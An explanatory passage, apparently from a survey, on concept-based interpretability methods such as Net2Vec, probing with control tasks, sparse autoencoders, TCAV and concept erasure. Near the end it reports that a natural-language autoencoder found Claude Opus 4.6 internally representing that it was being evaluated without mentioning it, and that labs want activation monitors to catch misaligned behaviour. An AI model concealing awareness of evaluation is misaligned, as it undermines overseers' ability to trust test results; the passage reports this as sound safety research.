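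Single-filter scores still help explain combinations of filters. In the last layer, filters with a higher IoU for a concept tended to have larger positive weights in that concept's detector. The correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts, compared with 47% in the first layer.

### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Fong and Vedaldi object to illustrating a filter with the images that activate it most, because these images are unusual. For many images of dogs or trains, the best single filter had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations reached the cut-off. A gallery of the strongest activations leaves such images out. It can also mislead by including images that lack the concept. The best filter for "train" in the last layer responded most strongly to 26 images that did not show trains.

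Fong and Vedaldi propose sampling the whole range instead. They calculate the IoU for each image separately, sort the images with an IoU above zero, and show one from each tenth of the list. For "dog" and "airplane", the areas marked by the learned combinations of filters made sense for most of these images, even in the lowest tenth, while the areas marked by the best single filters made sense only in the higher tenths. Since the list leaves out images with an IoU of zero, readers also need to know how many there were.

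### Concept vectors as embeddings

All concept vectors for a layer have one weight per filter, so researchers can compare them. Fong and Vedaldi treat them as embeddings, a term from language processing for lists of numbers that place similar words close together. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. These are the concepts nearest to "dog" in the last layer:

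| Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|
| cat (0.81) | muzzle (0.73) |
| horse (0.73) | paw (0.65) |
| muzzle (0.73) | tail (0.52) |
| ear (0.72) | nose (0.47) |
| tail (0.72) | torso (0.44) |

The lists differ because classification and segmentation are different tasks. An image that contains a dog usually contains a muzzle too, so the same evidence works for classifying both. In segmentation, the "dog" detector separates an animal's body from its background, and the same weights largely work for cats. The detector also trains only on images that contain dogs, so it seldom has to reject a cat. The similarity of 0.81 may therefore overstate how similarly the network represents dogs and cats.

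Word embeddings are known for arithmetic such as "king − man + woman = queen". Fong and Vedaldi tried this with concept vectors, and the concept nearest to "grass + blue − green" was "sky". But the similarity was only 0.17, an angle of 80 degrees. Among 682 random directions in 256 dimensions, the one nearest to any given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.2. The ranking is more interesting, because "sky" came first, ahead of "patio" and "greenhouse" at 0.10. Fong and Vedaldi show four such sums, too few to tell how often the arithmetic works.

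The weights are also hard to interpret because they can point in a different direction from the change that the concept causes in the activations. Suppose filter A responds to stripes and brightness, and filter B responds only to brightness. The best detector for stripes is A − B, because subtracting B cancels the effect of brightness. But adding stripes to an image changes only A. The detector's weights point along (1, −1), while the activations move along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away.

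Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this difference by adding known features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They compared trained weights with a simpler vector, the average activations for images with the feature minus the average for images without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the simpler vector was closer to the direction in which the activations moved. The trained weights were better at telling the two groups apart.

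So a filter can have a large weight without encoding the concept. In the colour example, filter C has the largest weight but is never active on red. This casts doubt on Fong and Vedaldi's suggestion to use a filter's share of the total weight as a measure of its share in encoding the concept.

A single vector trained on all the images of a concept can also hide differences within that concept, because it averages over them. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a separate vector for each image and looked for clusters among the vectors. In two networks that locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped, partly because the label "truck" covered everything from vans to semi-trailers.

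### Does the network use what the detector finds?

As with any probe, a successful Net2Vec detector does not show that the network uses the concept. The detector combines the filters with its own weights, and the network's next layer may combine them differently.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, show that a detector can find a concept that the network has not learned to use. They generated images of shapes in various colours and textures, and trained linear detectors on an untrained AlexNet with random weights. The detectors identified the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, because the colour information was still present after passing through the earlier layers.

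They then trained networks to recognise shapes while colour was irrelevant. Colour detectors became less accurate but still did better than guessing. When shape and colour both predicted the right answer perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly readable, but shape became harder to read from some layers than it had been before training. Comparing a network with an untrained copy can show which information training has strengthened. Fong and Vedaldi probed only trained networks, so their scores do not separate what AlexNet learned from what random filters would have preserved.

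A network can also fail to use information that a probe can read from its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing. In the vision transformers that count objects, one position in each layer gathers information for the final answer. According to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probes could read the count at that position with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the activations there changed the answer only when it was done in the final layers.

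### Control tasks

Before asking whether the network uses a concept, researchers need to know whether the detector found that concept in the activations or learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this with the language model ELMo. They trained detectors, called probes, to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's activations. A probe could do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual part of speech.

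For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This measure is unrelated to a filter's selectivity for a class.

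| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random labels nearly as well as it identifies parts of speech, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Net2Vec's detectors are linear, which is the safer choice, though even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right.

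Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Net2Vec's comparisons between layers could change in the same way.

Control tasks are harder to design for images because photographs, unlike words, usually don't recur. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested probes on vision-language models by shuffling the image labels, and found low accuracy. But no probe can predict a random label for an image it has never seen, so low accuracy on new images doesn't show that the probe can't memorise labels. A closer equivalent for Net2Vec would be an invented concept combining randomly chosen categories, such as bicycles, sheep and lamps. If a detector could find this "concept" in new images, its success with real concepts would be less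 impressive.

Other researchers have questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Control tasks had ranked the paper's own method as the least selective, while its other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if its final accuracy is the same.

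A failed detector is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that failure shows only that a linear probe cannot detect the property at that point in the network. The information may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect, or it may be in another layer.

None of these refinements tests whether the network uses the concept. Amnesic probing, introduced in 2021, tests this by removing the information a probe relies on and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this work found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to how much the information matters for the task. Later researchers added that the removal must eliminate the whole concept and leave unrelated information intact. That could be difficult for "dog" and "cat" in AlexNet's last layer. Their segmentation vectors have a similarity of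 0.81, so removing one direction would also remove much of the other.

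## Sparse autoencoders: learned features in place of filters

Net2Vec can look for a concept only if somebody has already labelled images of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns directions from one layer's activations without labels, and people name the directions afterwards. Researchers train it to approximate the layer's activations for each input using only a few of these directions. Most work with the method since 2023 has studied language models, but it applies equally to networks that process images.

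### Superposition

The method builds on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a layer encodes more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is any property the network encodes as a direction, whether or not people have a word for it.

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart.

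| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Octagonal | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The word STOP | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If an image contains only red, at a strength of 1, the layer's activations are (1, 0). Projecting these activations onto each feature's direction gives 1 for "red" and −0.5 for the other two. Replacing negative values with zero leaves only "red". The same method identifies each of the other features when it appears alone, although neither unit stands for a single concept.

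Features interfere with each other when they occur together. A red octagon without lettering gives (0.5, 0.87), so the sums for "red" and "octagonal" are only 0.5 each. A complete stop sign gives (0, 0), the same as an empty image. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, which is what "sparse" refers to. Larger layers can hold many features with little interference. In a layer of 768 units, for example, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero.

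### Encoder, decoder and loss

The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns the 768 activations for one patch of an image into 8,192 feature activations, most of which should be zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the layer's activations, x, by a grid of weights, adds constants, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of feature directions. The usual loss, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write out, is the average over all inputs of

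‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose.

The two-unit layer shows why the second term matters. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal both 1 × red and 2 × red + 1 × octagonal + 1 × STOP. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the description that uses "red" alone. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as competition, since activating a feature adds a penalty that only a better reconstruction can offset. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature activations for each input.

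Researchers then treat each feature as a unit. It has an activation at every position of an image, so the scores used to label filters also work for features. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually infer a feature's concept from the images that activate it most strongly, which can produce labels that are too broad. For networks connected to a language model, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead proposes switching a feature on while the network processes a blank white image and having the language model describe the result.

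The method has also worked on convolutional networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found features in early layers that researchers could not see by examining one neuron at a time.

### Can people tell what the features detect?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with six vision transformers. These networks divide an image into 196 or 256 square patches and calculate a list of activations for each patch. The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder with K = 38 on each network's final activations, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder for the smallest network had 3,840 features and the others had 7,680.

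They also trained a linear classifier on top of each network and used it to select features. For each of 559 photographs, one per broad category, they took the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering 500 to 1,300 different features.

Participants saw an artificial image generated to activate the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score compares p, the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, with p_μ, the same share for the average value. For a click above the average, the score is

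s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

If the average value exceeds 70% of the pixels and the clicked value exceeds 85% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. A click on an average value scores 0.5, the chance level.

In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words. CLIP, a vision-language model, was used to score how well each description fitted the feature's images. Mismatched descriptions and images average 0.19 on this scale. Another network was used to measure how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives the medians, with location scores out of 100.

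| Network | Trained on | Location | Fit of description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

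People could usually find where a feature was active. They did better with ViT-B than with any of the four newer networks of the same size, and a network's performance on other tasks did not predict how well people did with its features. Features with concentrated activations were easier to understand. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of how well they did, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last for both location and agreement.

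The clicking task improves on an older test in which people chose which of two images activated a unit. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples in that test with almost uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network, probably by ruling out the wrong image. The description scores are a less direct measure than the clicking task. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that a common score for the consistency of a feature's images depends strongly on which network is used to compare them. Colin and colleagues checked for this problem with six alternatives to their CLIP model and got similar results.

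The clicking task can miss an interpretation that is too broad. The new photograph was always one in which the feature was important, so a participant who took a dog feature for an "animal" feature would still click on the dog. The contributions also concern a classifier that the researchers added. The study compares networks with one another, so its scores do not measure how much the autoencoders contributed.

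### Random networks and random directions

One way to measure that contribution is to apply the method to networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used it to identify texts in which the words that activate the feature were correctly marked.

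The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. In a control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred, scores were close to chance.

Random networks may score well because they preserve structure in their input. If the input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same features are present at the same strengths. This resembles Hermann and Lampinen's finding that colour remains readable in an untrained AlexNet.

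Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference. The researchers do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Before that, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous feature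 could therefore miss it even if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well.

They then tested autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One version kept its random feature directions fixed, and another kept its random encoder fixed. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows the results for one type of autoencoder. Explained variance is the share of variation captured, and the probing score is the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature.

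| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test changes some features of the word "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks whether other facts about the city stay the same. Feature descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

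The soft-frozen version is only partly random. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a strong match in a layer of 2,304 units, where random similarities are around 0.02. The two fully fixed versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Their probing scores are more worrying, because with 73,728 features to choose from, some random ones detect a concept almost as well as learned ones.

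Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They also compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some of the trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They made this comparison by eye, without scores, so the evidence for vision models is weaker.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), learned features weighted by their rarity were better than the model's raw activations for matching mathematical statements written in different formal languages. Random features with the same weighting did worse than the raw activations on every task. Without the weighting, learned features also did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons.

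### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the autoencoder only uncovered features that already existed in the network, it should learn the same features whatever the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed and matched each feature with its closest counterpart. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

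Autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 features in a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these had good descriptions, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Autoencoders with the λ penalty had more features in common than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a layer's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

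Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs on average. Many features returned in nearly every run, while a smaller group returned in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often detected punctuation or fragments of words.

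The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the layer's space in each run. Suppose a network represents hue as a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might divide the circle into red, green and blue, and another into orange, turquoise and violet. Both would describe the same plane, but only the first would have a feature for "red". So the absence of a "red" feature is weak evidence that a network ignores red. Gerasimov and colleagues show that pooling features from several runs and keeping the most common ones gives a more stable autoencoder with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

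### Comparison with simple probes

Someone who has labels for a concept can train a probe on the layer directly, so the extra step of using an autoencoder needs a justification. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Wu and colleagues and one by a team at Google DeepMind, as evidence that other approaches often outperform autoencoders on practical tasks. This is still disputed, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a reply entitled *Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. The stronger argument for autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

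Ding and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train part of an autoencoder to predict the presence and position of named concepts, using labels from other networks, and let the rest find its own features. On photographs of faces, with only facial concepts named, the named part's error in an early layer of ResNet-18 was 1.47 times as high in the background as in the face. For an earlier method the ratio was 1.02, so the new concepts were better confined to the face. The named part is in effect a probe, so it has the same limits as evidence.

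### Labelled features and labelled filters

A labelled feature can capture a concept that is spread over many filters, even if the concept is missing from the probe dataset. Researchers can also add or remove the feature's direction in an intervention, and the reconstruction error roughly indicates how much of the layer the features leave out. A labelled filter has none of these advantages, but it is part of the network, and the next layer receives its activations. A feature belongs to a separate model, and its form depends on that model's size, seed and training data.

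The training data is a particular problem for the stop-sign classifier because "octagonal" and "STOP" always appear together on real roads. Suppose their directions are at right angles and each has a length of 1. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder would therefore tend to merge the two concepts even if the network represents them separately. Somebody might then label the merged feature "octagonal" and conclude that the network uses the sign's shape when it uses the lettering. Training the autoencoder on artificial signs like those of Dankworth and colleagues would remove the advantage of merging the concepts.

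### Practice at the end of 2026

The largest interpretability teams no longer treat a complete list of features as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety within 18 months over its earlier aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking them down into interpretable components. But newer models can solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems.

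*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of feature activations with a written description. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into text, and a second copy turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, but they still became more informative as training progressed. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

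Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a language model represents at each layer, using one linear map per layer instead of an autoencoder. Lindsey says that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, and that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

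## TCAV and concept removal: does the output depend on the concept?

Switching off a filter tests whether the output depends on that filter. A concept spread over many filters needs a test that works on a direction in activation space instead. The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It measures how a class score changes when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. Other tests remove the concept and check whether the output changes.

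### How TCAV works

To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect images of striped things (Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 images of a concept) and a set of random images. They record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights form the concept vector. Unlike Net2Vec's vectors, which have one weight per filter, TCAV's have one for every filter at every position, so they can also encode where in the image the concept appears.

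The researchers then run images of zebras through the network. For each image, they calculate the gradient of the zebra score, which lists how fast the score rises as each activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by the concept vector v, scaled to a length of 1, and adding up the products gives the derivative along the concept:

S = ∇h(a) · v

If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

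Suppose a layer has two units with activations a₁ and a₂, the later layers calculate the zebra score as h = a₁a₂ − 2a₁, and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). The gradient of h is then (a₂ − 2, a₁).

| Zebra image | Activations | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 3) | 1.8 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A step of 0.1 along the vector moves the first image's activations to (1.08, 3.06) and raises its zebra score from 1 to about 1.14, which is consistent with the derivative of 1.4.

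Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, with different random images each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Other researchers compare the scores with those of vectors trained to separate two random sets. A concept that passes these tests has a consistent effect on the class score, but the effect may be tiny, because TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives.

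### Zebras, captions and eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3. They compared "striped" with other textures for the zebra class. In one layer, "dotted" also had a high score, but it failed the significance test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important. They also found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons, although neither concept was a class label.

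Anyone would expect stripes to matter for zebras, so this result is only weak evidence that TCAV works. In a second experiment, where the right answer was known, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. Accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture grew with it. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of the important pixels correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

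In the medical case, the network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can threaten sight. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade. This fits the network's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate. A doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The network apparently misused a genuine medical concept, but nobody changed the concept's influence to see whether the errors went away.

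### Layers, examples and correlated concepts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested TCAV's reliability in *Explaining Explainability*, partly with artificial images whose classes they defined. For the class "solid red squares", one layer's score suggested that the concept "cross" made the class more likely and the next layer's score suggested the opposite, although the concept vectors detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a late layer's scores suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while earlier layers' scores suggested no effect.

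To measure how common such conflicts are, they calculated |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers in which a concept's score is above the average for random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0.5 if a quarter of them disagree. It averaged 0.87 for the ImageNet network, but 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less. Most conclusions would therefore stay the same if a different layer were tested, but an auditor who tests only one layer can't tell which ones.

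Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the next layer's value by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 changes nothing, so no single step in the later layer can match both effects. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a perfect match requires the calculation between the layers to have a very special form, which they consider unlikely in practice.

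The probe dataset matters even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for 32 concepts on the same layer of a scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was −0.02. The datasets differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A TCAV score for "rock" therefore depends partly on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training data.

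They also question whether networks recognise a scene by first recognising the objects in it. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom", so a network may not need to recognise them to recognise a bathroom.

The choice of images without the concept also affects the vector. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested medical concepts such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as the negative set, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" versions of a feature often became more similar to each other than to any other vector. The two versions shared a negative set, so both vectors may have encoded little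 more than the presence of the feature. The TCAV scores still looked plausible, with high values for irregular features in the malignant class, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores.

Correlated concepts also make TCAV scores hard to interpret. In one set of artificial images, triangles were the only shape that could be red. A network was trained on these images to recognise striped triangles of any colour, and TCAV gave "red" a high score. Without the correlation, the score was low. Nicolson and colleagues call the high score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. But this shows only that the network does not require red. It could still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle, which would never cause a mistake in these images. Testing the network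 on red striped squares would show whether it does. The same problem arises with "red" and "octagonal" on real roads, because stop signs are both.

The direction can also be wrong. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, the detector for stripes subtracts filter B from filter A, although adding stripes changes only A. Suppose a class score is −B, so it falls as images get brighter. A step in the detector's direction lowers B and raises the score for every image, so stripes get a TCAV score of 1 even though adding real stripes doesn't change the class score. The significance test wouldn't catch this, because the result is consistent.

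### Proposed remedies

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have suspiciously similar vectors, and mapping where in the image a vector has its largest weights. These checks can reveal a bad vector but don't repair it.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces TCAV's count of positive derivatives with the average of a smooth function. In the zebra example, tilting the concept vector by 11 degrees, to about (0.90, 0.44), changes the second image's derivative from 0.4 to −0.03. The TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because of this one image, whose derivative was already close to zero. With a sigmoid as the smooth function, the average would fall only from 0.63 to 0.57. The paper derives one setting that matches the average score over many concept vectors while needing only one, and another that gives a calibrated probability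 that the concept raises the class score. The method reduces noise from the choice of examples, but it doesn't separate concepts that a vector mixes, such as "red" and "triangle".

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes two alternatives to fitting the vector with the usual classifier. One uses a difference of averages, like the simpler vector that Pahde and colleagues tested, and the other replaces the vector with a region of the layer's space. The difference of averages should help with the stripes-and-brightness problem, as long as the concept images and the random images are equally bright.

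*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the disagreement between layers. It compresses a concept's vectors from all layers to the same number of dimensions, merges them into one, and translates the result back into a vector for each layer. The scores then vary much less between layers. However, training directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the layers use the concept similarly. The method could hide a real difference, such as a network using stripes in one layer but not in another.

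### Erasing concepts in combination

A derivative describes only a tiny step. A zebra score might rise with more stripes, yet "zebra" might still win if all the stripes were gone. Erasing the concept tests this directly. The simplest method subtracts the part of the activations z that lies along the concept vector c, which has a length of 1:

r = z − (c · z)c

Most erasure tests remove one concept at a time, which can miss concepts that substitute for each other. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for combinations of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the model's answer when all others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. Both must be minimal, meaning that the set would no longer have this effect if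 any concept were dropped from it, so one image can have several explanations of different sizes.

Suppose a network classifies a sign as a stop sign if the sign has the word STOP or is both red and octagonal. A complete stop sign has all three features, and keeping or removing each one gives eight combinations to test.

| Concepts kept | Answer |
|---|---|
| red, octagonal, STOP | stop sign |
| red, octagonal | stop sign |
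| red, STOP | stop sign |
| octagonal, STOP | stop sign |
| STOP | stop sign |
| red | other |
| octagonal | other |
| none | other |

The abductive explanations are {STOP} and {red, octagonal}. The contrastive ones are {red, STOP} and {octagonal, STOP}. Erasing any one concept doesn't change the output, so testing concepts one at a time would wrongly suggest that the network ignores all three. Each contrastive set contains at least one concept from every abductive set, because erasing it must break every sufficient combination. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of explanation together.

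Three concepts have 8 combinations, but the study's vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts have far too many to test. Strictly, a set is sufficient only if the answer stays the same whichever other concepts are restored. Canizales and colleagues instead test each set once, with all other concepts erased. This assumes that restoring a concept never turns the original answer into a different one. If the network in the example rejected signs with only "red" and "STOP", {STOP} would pass the single test without being sufficient.

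The researchers checked the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and class. So their abductive explanations are often sufficient only for some combinations of concepts. They prove that, for contrastive explanations, the simplified definition gives the same sets without the assumption.

### What the searches found

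Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, two versions of ResNet18 and two of VGG19 on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. They took their concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder by averaging its output for captions such as "a photo of a harbour", so they didn't need images labelled with concepts. For the other networks, they learned a linear map into CLIP's space, erased concepts there, and mapped the result back.

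Some images had hundreds or thousands of explanations. For a VGG19 that mistook lakes for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image. But in each of the four cases that the paper examines most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones.

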